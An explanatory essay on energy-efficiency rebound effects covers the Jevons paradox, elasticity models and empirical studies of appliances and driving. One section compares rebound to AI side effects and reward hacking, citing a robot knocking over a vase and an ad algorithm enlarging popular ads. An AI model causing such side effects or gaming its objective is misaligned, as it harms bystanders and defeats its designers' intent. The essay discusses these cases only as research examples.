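# Rebound effects as evidence on how locally optimized systems create aggregate side effects

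## What a rebound effect is, and what counts as a side effect

A rebound effect occurs when an efficiency gain saves less of a resource than expected because people and markets respond to the gain. Economists developed the idea for energy, and driving gives a simple example. Suppose an owner drives 15,000 kilometres a year in a car that burns 8 litres of petrol per 100 kilometres, or 1,200 litres a year, and replaces it with one that burns 20% less per kilometre. If the owner drives the same distance, the new car needs 960 litres. But each kilometre now costs less, so the owner drives 15,750 kilometres instead. The new car therefore burns 1,008 litres, and fuel use falls by 16% rather than 20%.

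The 240 litres are the potential saving, the figure an engineer gets by holding the driving fixed. The actual saving is 192 litres. Rebound, written R, is the share of the potential saving that went missing:

R = 1 − (actual saving / potential saving)

Here R is 1 − 192/240, or 20%. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) applies the same measure to an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A more efficient model should save 10 kilowatt-hours a year. If consumer and market responses add 1 back, rebound is 10%. The table gives results for the car under a wider range of responses.

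| Kilometres driven in the new car | Petrol burned (litres) | Actual saving (litres) | R | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 | 896 | 304 | −27% | Negative rebound |
| 15,000 | 960 | 240 | 0% | No rebound |
| 15,750 | 1,008 | 192 | 20% | Partial rebound |
| 18,750 | 1,200 | 0 | 100% | Full rebound |
| 20,000 | 1,280 | −80 | 133% | Backfire |

R is harder to measure than this arithmetic suggests, because the actual saving depends on how much petrol the owner would have burned that year in the old car, which nobody observes. If the owner changes jobs and the commute doubles, a simple before-and-after comparison would count the extra petrol as rebound, even though it has nothing to do with efficiency. Changes to other features of the product can also distort the measurement. Gillingham and colleagues separate a "zero-cost breakthrough", in which only efficiency improves, from a "policy-induced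 improvement", in which a regulation makes the product more efficient but may also make it more expensive, smaller or lighter. Only the breakthrough isolates the response to efficiency itself, but a government judging a particular rule needs the policy-induced figure, which includes the effects of everything the rule changed. Gillingham and colleagues think the literature often conflates the two and exaggerates rebound as a result.

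The estimated size of a rebound effect also depends on the time frame and on the boundary of the analysis, such as a household, a firm or a national economy. Sorrell (2007), in *The Rebound Effect*, a review of more than 500 studies and reports for the UK Energy Research Centre, insists that any estimate must state both. For climate change, the long-run effect on global energy use matters most and is the hardest to estimate.

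### Kinds of rebound

Direct rebound is greater use of the same service because efficiency made it cheaper. The 750 extra kilometres are direct rebound. Driving has become cheaper relative to other ways of spending money, so the owner drives on some trips they would once have taken by train. The owner is also slightly better off, and so buys a little more of most things, including driving. Firms respond in much the same way. When heat or power becomes cheaper, a factory uses more of it in place of labour and materials, and expands its output.

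Indirect rebound occurs when people spend the savings from greater efficiency on other goods, or change their use of related goods. Sorrell gives the example of a household that installs a more efficient central heating system and puts the savings towards an overseas holiday, which uses aviation fuel. The size of the rebound depends on what people buy. Gillingham and colleagues point out that a driver who spends petrol savings on books and films offsets far less of the energy saved than one who spends them on a flight.

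Economy-wide rebound is the total response, including changes in prices, wages, investment and growth. When American cars become more efficient, the United States buys less oil and the world price drops. Drivers in other countries then find petrol cheaper and buy more of it. Cheaper energy services can also make whole industries more profitable and draw investment into them. Writers classify these market effects differently. Sorrell counts price changes and growth as indirect rebound. A narrower usage limits "indirect" to respending and related goods, which has the advantage of separating a household's own choices from effects that arise only through markets.

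Backfire, also called the Jevons paradox, is rebound above 100%, so total use rises. For example, a family that can afford to heat only its living room might install a boiler that needs half as much gas per room, and then heat three rooms. Its gas use would rise by half, and R would be 200%. In the simplest setting, backfire requires a price elasticity of demand above one, meaning that a one percent fall in the price of a service raises the quantity bought by more than one percent.

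Rebound can also be negative, meaning that the saving is larger than engineers estimated. A family that buys an expensive efficient car may cancel a holiday flight to meet the loan payments, saving jet fuel as well as petrol. Sorrell calls this "super conservation" and thinks that negative rebound across a whole economy is possible in theory but unlikely in practice.

None of these terms implies that anyone is worse off. The owner of the efficient car chose the extra trips and presumably enjoys them. Gillingham and colleagues conclude that rebound lowers total welfare only if the external costs of the extra consumption exceed these private gains. An external cost, or negative externality, falls on people outside a transaction and is missing from its price, as the harm from exhaust fumes is missing from the price of petrol.

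### From Jevons to Saunders

The argument began with coal in 1865, when many people in Britain hoped that better engines and furnaces would make the country's reserves last longer. In *The Coal Question*, William Stanley Jevons called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to equate economical use of fuel with lower consumption. He reasoned that the coal an industry burns equals the number of works times the average coal burned in each. If blast furnaces need less coal per ton of iron, profits rise, new capital enters the trade, the price of pig iron falls and buyers want more of it. Eventually, the greater number of furnaces more than makes up for the lower consumption of each. Where that doesn't happen within one trade, Jevons argued, the trade's progress increases activity in others, which burn the coal instead.

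Jevons reported that the coal needed per ton of iron in Scotland had fallen to less than a third of its former amount, and that total coal consumption had then grown tenfold, which implies that iron output grew more than thirtyfold. Alone, this is weak evidence, because it doesn't show how much demand for iron would have grown anyway in the age of railways. The history of the steam engine is better evidence for Jevons's claim. Thomas Savery's early engine wasted so much heat that almost nobody could afford to run it: "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Successive improvements raised the work done per bushel of coal about tenfold in under a century, and each one made new uses profitable. This history at least supports an argument about what would have happened without the improvements, since an engine too costly to run would have stayed out of most mines and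 mills.

Jevons excluded coal burned in the home, about a third of the total, from his claim. He accepted that households could burn less by giving up some comfort. Later discussions of a "Jevons paradox" often omit this exception.

The subject came up again after the oil shocks of the 1970s, when governments began to write efficiency standards. In *Economic Implications of Mandated Efficiency in Standards for Household Appliances*, Khazzoom (1980) objected that official forecasts mechanically assumed a 1% gain in appliance efficiency would cut energy demand by 1%. When appliances become more efficient, people use them more, buy more of them, and use related equipment more. Khazzoom concluded that indiscriminate standards would backfire, though selective ones combined with reliance on prices could work.

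Besen and Johnson (1981), in *Economic implications of mandated efficiency standards for household appliances*, answered Khazzoom by pointing out that a standard which forces people to buy more expensive equipment raises the combined cost of owning and running it. People then want less of the service, and since each unit of service also takes less energy, energy use has to fall. They accepted that Khazzoom's result could still occur in some circumstances. Their objection applies beyond appliances because it ties rebound to the full cost of a service, and an efficiency gain that costs more than it saves gives nobody a reason to consume more.

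The British economist Len Brookes made the wider claim about whole economies. In *Energy Efficiency and The Greenhouse Effect* (1990), he replied to a paper that rated investment in efficiency as several times more cost-effective than nuclear power for limiting greenhouse gases. Brookes answered that people had known for at least 125 years, going back to Jevons, that more efficient energy use goes with higher total consumption. This claim describes an association and has the same gap as the Scottish iron figures.

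Saunders (1992), in *The Khazzoom-Brookes Postulate and Neoclassical Growth*, named the postulate and stated it in a form that economists could test. It holds that, with real energy prices fixed, efficiency gains raise energy consumption above what it would have been without them. Any sound definition of rebound must make this comparison explicit. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *The Energy Rebound Battle*, Saunders was the first to put the proposition into the formal mathematics of neoclassical economics. In the models, the result could occur under fairly reasonable conditions, because efficiency makes energy effectively cheaper and also speeds up economic growth. Saunders cautioned that the analysis made the postulate harder to dismiss but by no means proved it.

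Sorrell suggests that "Jevons-Brookes postulate" would have been a more accurate name than "Khazzoom-Brookes postulate", because Khazzoom's work dealt only with direct rebound. More importantly, readers often confuse the postulate's claim that backfire is the normal outcome with the claim that some rebound occurs, which hardly any energy economist doubts. Sorrell judged the postulate unverified, and Gillingham and colleagues found little support for it in later research.

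### Side effects in alignment research

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people want. Its use of the term "side effect" goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which lists five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. The paper's example is a robot trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The designer rewards the robot for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. Since the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over if that is quicker.

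A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can add a penalty for breaking it. Amodei and colleagues doubt that this scales, because a room also has electrical sockets to short out and walls to damage, and nobody can list every possible disruption. The underlying problem is that an objective that rewards one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives everything else no value, so a system optimizing it may cause a major disruption for even a tiny advantage in its task. Amodei and colleagues class side effects among the failures of a wrong objective, which persist even with perfect learning and unlimited data.

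Here, a side effect is a change an AI system makes to its surroundings that its objective neither requires nor penalizes. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments for learning agents, describes what the objective leaves out as implicit constraints. For example, someone who asks for a box to be moved also wants the furniture left unscratched, but doesn't say so. The paper emphasizes changes that are hard or impossible to reverse. Proposed remedies include impact measures, which subtract a larger penalty from the agent's reward the more it changes the world.

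*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) argues that a side effect does not necessarily show that the designer chose a bad goal. A system can pursue a legitimate objective that matches its user's aims and still cause negative side effects, because its model of the world is incomplete or because conditions have changed since training. In one case the paper describes, the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida wanted the floor vacuumed, but the robot ran over animal faeces and continued its cleaning cycle, spreading the mess around the house.

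Not every side effect is bad. Amodei and colleagues expect unplanned changes to do harm on average, since the existing state of the world may already reflect what people prefer. But they treat avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, and note that a side effect everyone likes doesn't need to be prevented. Economists make a similar point about rebound: the extra kilometres matter to other people because of the fumes, congestion and carbon dioxide.

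A fuel-efficiency standard resembles the robot's reward in that it sets a target for litres per kilometre but attaches no value to the number of kilometres driven. Its side effects are harder to find by inspection. Anyone watching the robot can see the vase fall and trace the breakage to one movement of one machine. An engineer who takes the new car apart finds no fault, because it burns 20% less fuel per kilometre, as promised, and the owner has behaved sensibly too. The world oil price falls only because there are millions of such cars, each with no measurable effect on its own, and other people use part of the extra petrol.

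Amodei and colleagues do discuss one feedback loop, but they classify it as reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designer didn't intend. In their example, an algorithm shows popular advertisements in larger type, which makes them more popular still. A careful engineer could find that loop in the algorithm's own choices and click data. Rebound, however, works through prices and the decisions of people who have no dealings with the system. This leaves open whether the system "makes" the resulting change, a question that doesn't arise in the vase example.

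Rebound occurs even when each local optimizer, such as the car designer or the driver, does its job. It may therefore be evidence of a kind of side effect that inspecting one system at a time will miss. How misleading such an inspection is depends on the size of the rebound. If rebound is 10%, an analyst who looks only at the car slightly overstates the saving but gets the direction right. If it is above 100%, the same analyst reports a saving when total consumption has gone up.

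## Theory: when extra demand cancels an efficiency gain

The size of a direct rebound depends on how much more of a service people use when it gets cheaper. Let E be the energy a device uses, h its efficiency (for a car, kilometres per litre) and S the amount of service it provides, so that S = hE. If energy costs p per unit, each unit of service costs p/h, so a more efficient device makes the service cheaper even when the price of energy stays the same.

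Suppose demand for the service has a constant price elasticity e. That means S = k(p/h)^(−e), where k is a constant. Replacing S with hE and solving for E gives

E = k × p^(−e) × h^(e − 1)

With p fixed, energy use is proportional to h^(e − 1), so a 1% rise in efficiency changes energy use by about (e − 1)%. If use of the service stayed constant, energy use would fall by about 1%. For small gains, extra demand therefore cancels a share e of the expected saving. This share is the rebound, and it equals the price elasticity of demand for the service. Backfire, where energy use rises, requires an elasticity above 1.

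The threshold of 1 can be explained in terms of spending. People spend (p/h) × S on the service, which equals the fuel bill, pE. Since p is fixed, energy use rises only if people spend more in total on the service after it becomes cheaper. If better efficiency halves the fuel cost of a kilometre, drivers must more than double their driving before they burn more petrol.

The efficient car in the earlier example burned 20% less petrol per kilometre, so it went 25% further on each litre. If e is 0.3, driving rises by 6.9%, and petrol use falls to 1.25^(−0.7), or 85.5% of its old level. The saving is 14.5% instead of 20%, so rebound is about 28%. This is slightly below 30% because rebound equals e only for very small efficiency gains.

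| Price elasticity e | Change in driving | Change in petrol use | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −20% | 0% |
| 0.3 | +6.9% | −14.5% | 28% |
| 0.5 | +11.8% | −10.6% | 47% |
| 1 | +25% | 0% | 100% |
| 1.5 | +39.8% | +11.8% | 159% |

Jevons's steam engines plausibly belong in the bottom row because they gained new uses with each improvement. A household that already heats every room belongs nearer the top.

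The derivation assumes that the efficiency gain is free, that no other prices change, and that e stays constant as the service gets cheaper. In *Energetic and Economic Aspects of Rebound, Part I*, Heun, Semieniuk and Brockway (2025) object to the last assumption. Elasticities usually shift as consumption changes, so a constant one is only an approximation for a large gain. The other two assumptions matter more, and most of the theoretical literature consists of attempts to relax them.

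### Firms and economic growth

For a firm, the effect of an efficiency gain depends on how easily energy can replace other inputs. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. If σ is 0, the firm needs its inputs in fixed proportions. If σ is 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case), each input's share of the firm's costs stays the same whatever the prices.

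Saunders used σ to study rebound in a growing economy. Stern (2020) sets out the algebra in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?* for an economy that makes a single product from capital, labour and energy. The price of energy and the supply of labour are fixed, and the stock of capital is also fixed in the short run. Firms buy energy until the last unit adds as much to output as it costs.

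Now let energy efficiency rise by 1%. Energy use per unit of output changes by (σ − 1)%, so substitution alone gives a rebound of σ. But output also grows, because the same fuel does more work. It grows by the increase in useful energy multiplied by S_E, energy's share of total costs. The increase in useful energy, per 1% of extra efficiency, is R itself: if R is 0, firms get the same work from less fuel, and if R is 1, they burn as much as before and get 1% more work. So R = σ + S_E × R, which rearranges to

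R = σ / (1 − S_E)

In the long run, firms also respond to higher output by building up capital, which raises output further. Rebound is then σ + S_E[α + σ(1 − α)]/S_L, where S_L is labour's share of costs and α is capital's weight in the combination of capital and labour. In Stern's example, σ is 0.7, the energy share is 0.1 and the labour share is 0.6, so α is one third. Long-run rebound is then about 83%, compared with 78% in the short run.

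Of those 83 percentage points, 70 come from substitution and 13 from growth. The growth term is small because energy is only a tenth of costs, but it still lowers the σ above which backfire occurs. With these cost shares, that threshold falls from 1 to 0.9 in the short run and 0.85 in the long run.

### When every price can move

Saunders's model has one product and a fixed energy price. Lemoine (2018), in *General Equilibrium Rebound from Energy Efficiency Innovation*, models an economy with any number of industries, each combining labour and energy to make a different good. A separate sector uses labour and energy to supply the energy. Households decide what to buy and how many hours to work. If all prices stay fixed, rebound in an industry equals its σ. Once prices can adjust, several further effects appear, some of which reduce rebound.

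One mechanism works through the price of the industry's product. An industry that needs less energy per unit of output can charge less, so households buy more from it, which raises its energy use. But the lower price also means that each unit of output earns less, which discourages firms from buying inputs. Energy use rises on balance only if households switch between goods more readily than the industry switches between inputs, meaning that ε, the elasticity of substitution between consumer goods, exceeds σ, the elasticity of substitution between inputs.

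This is the mechanism in Jevons's pig iron example. Lemoine shows that it produces backfire by itself only if ε minus σ, multiplied by energy's share of the industry's costs, is greater than 1. If energy is 10% of an industry's costs and σ is 0.5, ε would have to exceed 10.5. Lemoine, following other recent models, sets ε at 0.9. The condition is easier to meet where energy makes up most of the cost, but even then Jevons's argument holds only if buyers are very sensitive to price.

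An expanding industry also needs workers. If total hours worked are fixed, wages have to adjust, which typically reduces energy demand and offsets part of the effect of cheaper goods. If people will work longer at the going wage, the extra hours bring extra income, and energy use rises instead.

The energy sector's own consumption matters more than either. Power stations and refineries use a lot of energy, so when other industries need less, the energy sector shrinks and uses less itself. In Lemoine's figures for the United States, this multiplies a saving made elsewhere by about 1.2, after a small correction for the labour that the energy sector releases. Construction has a σ of only 0.15, so at fixed prices it would achieve 85% of the engineer's estimate. The multiplier raises that to 102%, which makes rebound −2%. It would also enlarge the increase in energy use in any industry that backfires.

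Efficiency gains in the energy sector can cause backfire even if the sector itself has almost no room for substitution. A more efficient power station makes electricity cheaper for all other industries, which then shift towards using more of it. The published version of *General equilibrium rebound from energy efficiency innovation* reports that price adjustments lower rebound from 39% to 28% for gains in consumer goods industries, but raise it from 42% to 80% for gains in energy supply.

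These results depend on an assumption about energy supply. In Lemoine's model, producers can supply more or less energy at the same unit cost, so a fall in demand does not by itself make energy cheaper. Gillingham and colleagues assume instead that unit costs rise with the amount supplied, so lower demand reduces the price, as in the earlier example of American cars and world oil. *The energy efficiency rebound effect in general equilibrium* (Böhringer and Rivers, 2018) also includes rebound through energy prices. This price effect may weaken over time. Stern cites the economist Karen Turner's suggestion that energy companies facing weak demand eventually invest less, which would make long-run rebound smaller than short-run rebound.

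### Efficiency gains that cost money

Besen and Johnson objected in 1981 that a mandatory standard raises the price of equipment. Fullerton and Ta (2020), in *Costs of energy efficiency mandates can reverse the sign of rebound*, included that price increase in a general equilibrium model and compared a mandate with a free technical advance. Households in the model buy energy and energy-efficient features, combine them to get services such as heating and driving, and spend the rest of their income on other goods. Fullerton and Ta chose parameters to resemble the American economy in 2015, when household cars and appliances accounted for about 42% of energy use.

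The first case is an invention that makes cars and appliances 10% more efficient at no cost, in a country without efficiency standards. An engineer would predict a 4.2% fall in national energy use. Rebound cancels about 12% of that saving, roughly two thirds of it because people use their cars and appliances more and the rest because they buy more of other things.

Next, the government tightens an existing standard by 10%. The running cost of a kilometre or a warm room falls as much as before, so households have the same reason to substitute towards these services. But they must now pay for more expensive equipment, which leaves them less to spend on everything, including other goods that take energy to make. Total rebound is therefore slightly negative. This result depends on how steeply the cost of efficiency rises. Fullerton and Ta assume that 1% more efficiency raises its cost by 3%.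 If the figure were 2%, rebound from the standard would be slightly positive.

The last case combines the two. A free invention becomes available in a country whose standard already forces people to buy more efficiency than they want. Manufacturers use the invention to meet the standard more cheaply, so cars and appliances remain only as efficient as before. Households spend the money they save, and national energy use rises by about 0.5%. This backfire doesn't require unusually strong demand for driving or heating. Fullerton and Ta accept that regulators might later tighten the standard in response to the lower costs, which their model leaves out.

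The argument for negative rebound depends on Fullerton and Ta's disputed assumption that consumers are well informed and already buy all the efficiency that is worth its price to them. If people instead overlook efficient appliances that would save them money, a standard makes them richer, and its effects are much like those of the free invention.

In this model, negative rebound occurs because households have become poorer, so it is not good in itself. Fullerton and Ta calculate that the stricter standard is worth its cost only if a ton of carbon dioxide does more than $129 of damage.

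### Cheaper machines and the case for backfire

Some economists treat efficiency as a choice that firms make whenever they invest. In Rausch and Schwerin (2018), *Does Higher Energy Efficiency Lower Economy-Wide Energy Use?*, a firm can pay more for a machine that needs less energy, but it cannot change how much energy the machine needs after installing it. Economists call this kind of capital "putty-clay" because it is flexible like putty before the purchase and fixed like hardened clay afterwards.

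Firms in the model choose more efficient machines when energy becomes more expensive or when machines become cheaper. Higher energy prices reduce energy use, but cheaper machines increase it, even though each machine is more efficient. An earlier working paper, Rausch and Schwerin's *Long-Run Energy Use and the Efficiency Paradox*, draws the same contrast. When Rausch and Schwerin fitted the 2018 model to the American economy since the Second World War, they found that cheaper machines had raised energy use by more than higher energy prices had lowered it. They concluded that greater efficiency had increased energy consumption.

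This is weaker evidence for backfire than it appears. Stern points out that in this model cheaper capital raises energy use whatever values the parameters take. Fitting the model to data can therefore show how large the increase was, but can't test whether there was one. The model also doesn't separate new energy-saving technology from the ordinary replacement of energy by capital, so its "efficiency gains" include more than Saunders's do. The *International Economic Review* withdrew Rausch and Schwerin's article after accepting it. The notice cites an unresolved authorship dispute and mentions no error in the analysis.

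*Energy Efficiency and Directed Technical Change* (Casey, 2017) also uses a putty-clay growth model, and finds that policy cannot reduce energy use in the long run without raising energy prices. If so, efficiency mandates and research subsidies alone would do little for the climate. Fullerton and Ta do get extra savings from a stricter standard, but their model covers a single period, so it leaves out any later growth that could raise energy use again.

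The choice of model also affects how high energy prices would have to be to meet the same international climate goals. Casey calculates that prices in 2055 would need to be 273% above their level without intervention, compared with 136% in a standard Cobb-Douglas model, where firms can substitute away from energy more easily.

### Following one household's savings

Heun and colleagues start with one consumer who upgrades one device, such as a car or a lamp, rather than with whole industries, as general equilibrium models do. Heun and colleagues then track energy and money through four stages.

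They call the first stage the emplacement effect. It covers the energy needed to make, maintain and dispose of the new device, before anyone changes their behaviour. A complicated device may take more energy to build than the old one, but less per year of use if it lasts longer.

The substitution effect comes next. It is the consumer's response to the service becoming cheaper relative to other goods. To isolate it, Heun and colleagues imagine cutting the budget until the consumer is exactly as well off as before the upgrade. The consumer then uses more of the service and buys less of everything else, so direct rebound is positive at this stage and indirect rebound is usually negative.

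The income effect occurs when the consumer gets that money back and spends it, partly on the same service and partly on other goods. How they divide it is uncertain. In the basic version of the framework, people increase both in proportion, but someone who already drives as much as they want would spend it all on other things, which typically use less energy per dollar.

In the final stage, the macroeconomic effect, the household's upgrade counts as a productivity gain, which leads to further growth and energy use elsewhere in the economy. Heun and colleagues describe this as the first link between the household and the wider economy that analysts can put numbers into. Their treatment is simpler than Lemoine's because it holds energy prices fixed except in an extension.

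The framework converts spending on other goods into energy by multiplying each dollar by the economy's average energy intensity. Suppose a dollar buys 25 megajoules of petrol, while the average dollar spent on other things uses 5 megajoules. A driver who spends the whole saving on other things then causes a rebound of 5/25, or 20%. Respending alone could produce backfire only if the other purchases used more energy per dollar than petrol does. According to Stern, Turner argues that indirect rebound could even be negative, because producing a dollar's worth of energy takes more energy than producing a dollar's worth of most other goods.

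### What the models leave open

A model's mathematical form can determine how much rebound it predicts, whatever the data. Heun and colleagues reject the Cobb-Douglas form for consumers because its substitution and income effects always add up to 100% rebound, as happens in the simple derivation when e is 1.

Even a more flexible model may or may not predict backfire, depending on which plausible inputs are used. Stern finds no consensus on σ for the economy as a whole, though some research puts it between 0.6 and 1. For that range, with the cost shares from the earlier example, the long-run version of Saunders's formula gives a rebound of 72% to 117%. Stern judges that theory explains the mechanisms but is "not especially helpful" for estimating the size of rebound.

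Theory narrows down what researchers need to measure. The most important factor is how readily people and firms shift towards a service or an input when it gets cheaper. The next most important are energy's share of costs, the purchase price of the improvement, whether the improvement occurs in the energy sector or elsewhere, and how the price of energy responds to demand.

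## Household and driver studies

The elasticity behind direct rebound is hard to measure because people who expect to use a machine heavily have the most reason to buy an efficient one. Researchers therefore look for households that got efficient machines for some other reason. In 1997, for example, the US Department of Energy gave away efficient washing machines in Bern, a Kansas farming town of about 200 people.

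Davis (2008), in *Durable goods and residential demand for energy and water*, analysed a household trial of high-efficiency washing machines. Of the 171 households in the local water district, 98 volunteered and 95 kept records throughout. For about two months they weighed each load of laundry and noted how much water their old machines used. The organizers then replaced every machine with the same new model, and the households kept records for three more months. They paid for their own energy and water the whole time.

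The new washing machines needed 48% less energy and 41% less water to wash the same amount. Households responded by washing 5.6% more clothes, which implies a rebound in energy use of about 6%. This estimate may be too high, since the new machines also had bigger drums and almost all of the increase came from fuller loads. After adjusting for the weather and the day of the week, Davis estimated the price elasticity at 0.06.

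Davis compared each household with itself rather than with a separate control group, so other changes between June and October could have affected the result. The elasticity was also 0.06 when Davis used only July and August, which makes a seasonal explanation less likely. Bias from volunteering is harder to rule out. The result would be biased if the volunteers were unusually sensitive to running costs, though not if they simply had more laundry than their neighbours.

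Laundry also takes a lot of time. Davis estimated that time made up 79% of the full cost of washing with the old machines and 92% with the new ones, so even a large cut in energy costs lowered the full cost of washing a pound of clothes only slightly. Heating and cooling take almost no time, and people respond more when heating and cooling get cheaper. Davis cites a field trial in Florida that gave a random sample of homes free insulation and other improvements. The trial found elasticities of 0.13 for air conditioning and 0.08 to 0.12 for electric heating.

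### Refrigerators and air conditioners in Mexico

In 2009 the Mexican government began subsidizing households that replaced a refrigerator or air conditioner at least ten years old with an efficient one. Recycling centres destroyed the old appliances. Davis, Fuchs and Gertler (2012), in *Cash for Coolers*, matched 957,080 participating households to their electricity bills. They paired each with the nearest nonparticipating household on the meter reader's route, often the one next door, as a control. They compared how consumption changed in the two groups, which removes the effects of weather and national trends.

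A new refrigerator cut a household's electricity use by 11 kilowatt-hours a month, or about 7%. The 2014 version of *Cash for Coolers* reports 8%. The monthly reduction amounts to 132 kilowatt-hours a year, compared with the 481 the World Bank had predicted. A new air conditioner raised consumption by about 80 kilowatt-hours a year, nearly all of it in summer, whereas the World Bank had predicted annual savings of 1,200.

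If the World Bank's predictions are taken as the potential savings, rebound was 73% for refrigerators and 107% for air conditioners. But these figures mix rebound with other reasons for the shortfall. Most families leave a refrigerator plugged in all day, so they can hardly use it more. Davis and colleagues point instead to larger refrigerators, extra features such as ice dispensers, and old appliances that had worked badly or not at all. Replacing a broken refrigerator with an efficient one increases electricity use without any change in habits. (The larger size might itself be a response to lower running costs, in which case some of it does belong under rebound.)

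The potential saving from the air conditioners is also uncertain, so they are not a clear case of backfire. Davis and colleagues calculated that ten years of technical progress should have saved only about 100 kilowatt-hours a year at typical American hours of use. Relative to that saving, rebound would be 180%. For longer running hours alone to explain the whole increase in electricity use, households would have had to run their air conditioners 26% more. That implies an elasticity of about 2, compared with an earlier American estimate of 0.27. Davis and colleagues did not rule out an elasticity of 2, but they considered a combination of causes more likely.

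They also argue that rebound depends on how much of a service people already get. A rich household keeps its rooms at the ideal temperature whatever it costs, so its demand is saturated. A poorer one may run the air conditioner only on the hottest days, and will use it more if it becomes cheaper to run. Low estimates from rich countries may therefore understate rebound in places where energy demand is growing fastest. Davis and colleagues cite a forecast that energy consumption would grow by 85% between 2010 and 2035 outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and by 18% within it.

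### Driving in the short and the long run

Researchers have studied cars much more than washing machines. In their meta-analysis, *The rebound effect in road transport*, Dimitropoulos and colleagues (2018) statistically combined 1,120 estimates from 74 studies. They found that direct rebound averaged about 10–12% in the short run and 26–29% in the long run. At those rates, a car that should save 240 litres of petrol a year would lose about 26 litres of that saving at first and 66 litres eventually.

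Rebound grows over the years because drivers need time to respond fully. In the first few months they can take extra trips. Over several years they can also move further from work, accept a more distant job or buy a second car. A government that evaluates a fuel-economy rule after one year will therefore count some savings that later disappear.

Long-run estimates are also less certain, because researchers often infer them from how strongly one year's driving depends on the previous year's. In a common type of model, long-run rebound equals short-run rebound divided by 1 − a, where a is the share of last year's driving that carries over into this year. If short-run rebound is 11%, long-run rebound is 27.5% when a is 0.6 and 22% when a is 0.5. Driving may persist because people adjust slowly, but also because an unmeasured influence, such as a local economic boom, lasts for several years.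 Treating the second kind of persistence as slow adjustment can overstate long-run rebound. *The Effect of Improved Fuel Economy on Vehicle Miles Traveled* (Small and Van Dender, 2005) analyzes American states from 1966 to 2001 using a method designed to separate the two.

The individual estimates vary widely around these averages. Dimitropoulos and colleagues trace most of the variation to the time horizon, the type of data, the statistical method and the elasticity measured. They also find that rebound has declined over time and is larger where incomes are lower, petrol is more expensive or population is denser. The link with income fits the idea of saturation. An OECD working paper of the same title, with 76 studies, gives averages of 12% in the short run and 32% in the long run, so the long-run figure changes by several points depending on the method and which studies are included. An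 encyclopedia entry, *The rebound effect for car transport* (2021), puts the most reliable estimates at 10–20%.

Researchers disagree partly about what else changes when a car becomes more efficient. In *Vehicle Miles (Not) Traveled*, West, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) studied "Cash for Clunkers", a two-month American programme in 2009 that subsidized people who traded in an inefficient vehicle for a more efficient one. A household whose old vehicle was officially rated at 18 miles per gallon qualified, but one whose vehicle was rated at 19 did not. Households just above and below the cutoff should otherwise be much alike, so comparing them is close to an experiment. Those who qualified bought cars that cost less to run per mile but were also smaller and less powerful, and they did not drive more.

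A smaller car is less pleasant to drive, and this may have cancelled the attraction of cheaper miles. *US Gasoline Response to Vehicle Fuel Efficiency* gives some support to this explanation. It estimates long-run direct rebound at about 20% using the usual method, but at 40–50% after controlling for horsepower or vehicle size. Rebound from a pure gain in efficiency may therefore be considerably larger than rebound from a rule that manufacturers meet by making cars smaller.

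### Where the saved money goes

Studies of driving or laundry leave out indirect rebound, which comes from what people buy with the money they save. *How to Explain the Huge Differences in Rebound Estimates* (Schütt, Jacksohn and colleagues, 2025) is the first meta-regression of household rebound, and relates the size of each estimate to features of the study behind it. Across 1,118 estimates from 43 studies, total household rebound averages about 41–52%. This is higher than the averages for driving, partly because it includes indirect rebound, but the difference does not measure indirect rebound because the estimates cover many services besides driving.

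Schütt and colleagues explain the variation by the type of data, the scenario researchers assumed and details of how they estimated rebound. Their definition of rebound also covers "sufficiency" changes, such as a family turning down its heating and then spending what it saves. They report that their model predicts rebound with only small errors, so the disagreement in the literature is far from random. However, the number of estimates makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because each study supplies 26 on average, and estimates from the same study often share data and assumptions.

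Researchers often estimate the energy used by respending with input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other industry. Suppose a family saves €100 on petrol and spends it on restaurant meals. For each euro of sales, restaurants burn 2 megajoules and buy €0.40 of food. The food industry burns 6 megajoules per euro of sales and buys €0.25 of its own products, such as flour for bread. If F is the total energy, in megajoules, needed to produce a euro of food, then F = 6 + 0.25F, so F is 8. A euro of restaurant meals therefore takes 2 + 0.40 × 8 = 5.2 megajoules.

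The family's meals use 520 megajoules. If a euro of petrol contains 25 megajoules, the family saved 2,500 megajoules, so indirect rebound is about 21%. With many industries, the same calculation becomes a matrix equation. Let f list the energy each industry burns per euro of sales, and let A record what each industry buys from the others per euro of sales. The total energy behind a euro of each product is e = f(I − A)^(−1), where I is the identity matrix. A multiregional table adds foreign industries, so the total for a Spanish family's new television includes the energy used to make it in China.

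Researchers must still decide how households would spend the money. The simplest assumption is that they divide it in the same proportions as their existing budget. Another is that they spend it as people do when their budgets grow, with more going to holidays than to bread. *Living up to expectations* (2015), a study of British households by Chitnis and Sorrell, also allows for substitution, in which cheaper heating can change what people buy even apart from the money it saves. Font Vivanco and Meshulam, in *Driving Impact?*, criticize the usual assumption that a new activity perfectly replaces an old one. Some carsharing trips, for instance, replace a drive in the user's own car, but others might replace a bus ride or no trip at all.

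*Worldwide Rebound Effects* (Bordón-Lesme, Chen and Freire González, 2025) applied the input-output method to 43 countries and five regions that cover the rest of the world. It found that respending caused backfire, meaning rebound above 100%, in 56% of these countries and regions for all types of household energy combined, and in 81% for coal. The supplement to the journal version (Freire-González, Chen and Bordón-Lesme, 2026) gives results by country, and the table shows some of them for all energy types combined.

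| Country | Rebound if households keep their existing spending pattern | Rebound if they spend as they do when budgets grow |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 22% | 13% |
| United States | 59% | 38% |
| United Kingdom | 95% | 35% |
| France | 159% | 67% |
| Japan | 185% | 62% |
| India | 199% | 360% |
| Germany | 414% | 276% |
| China | 1,128% | 3,402% |

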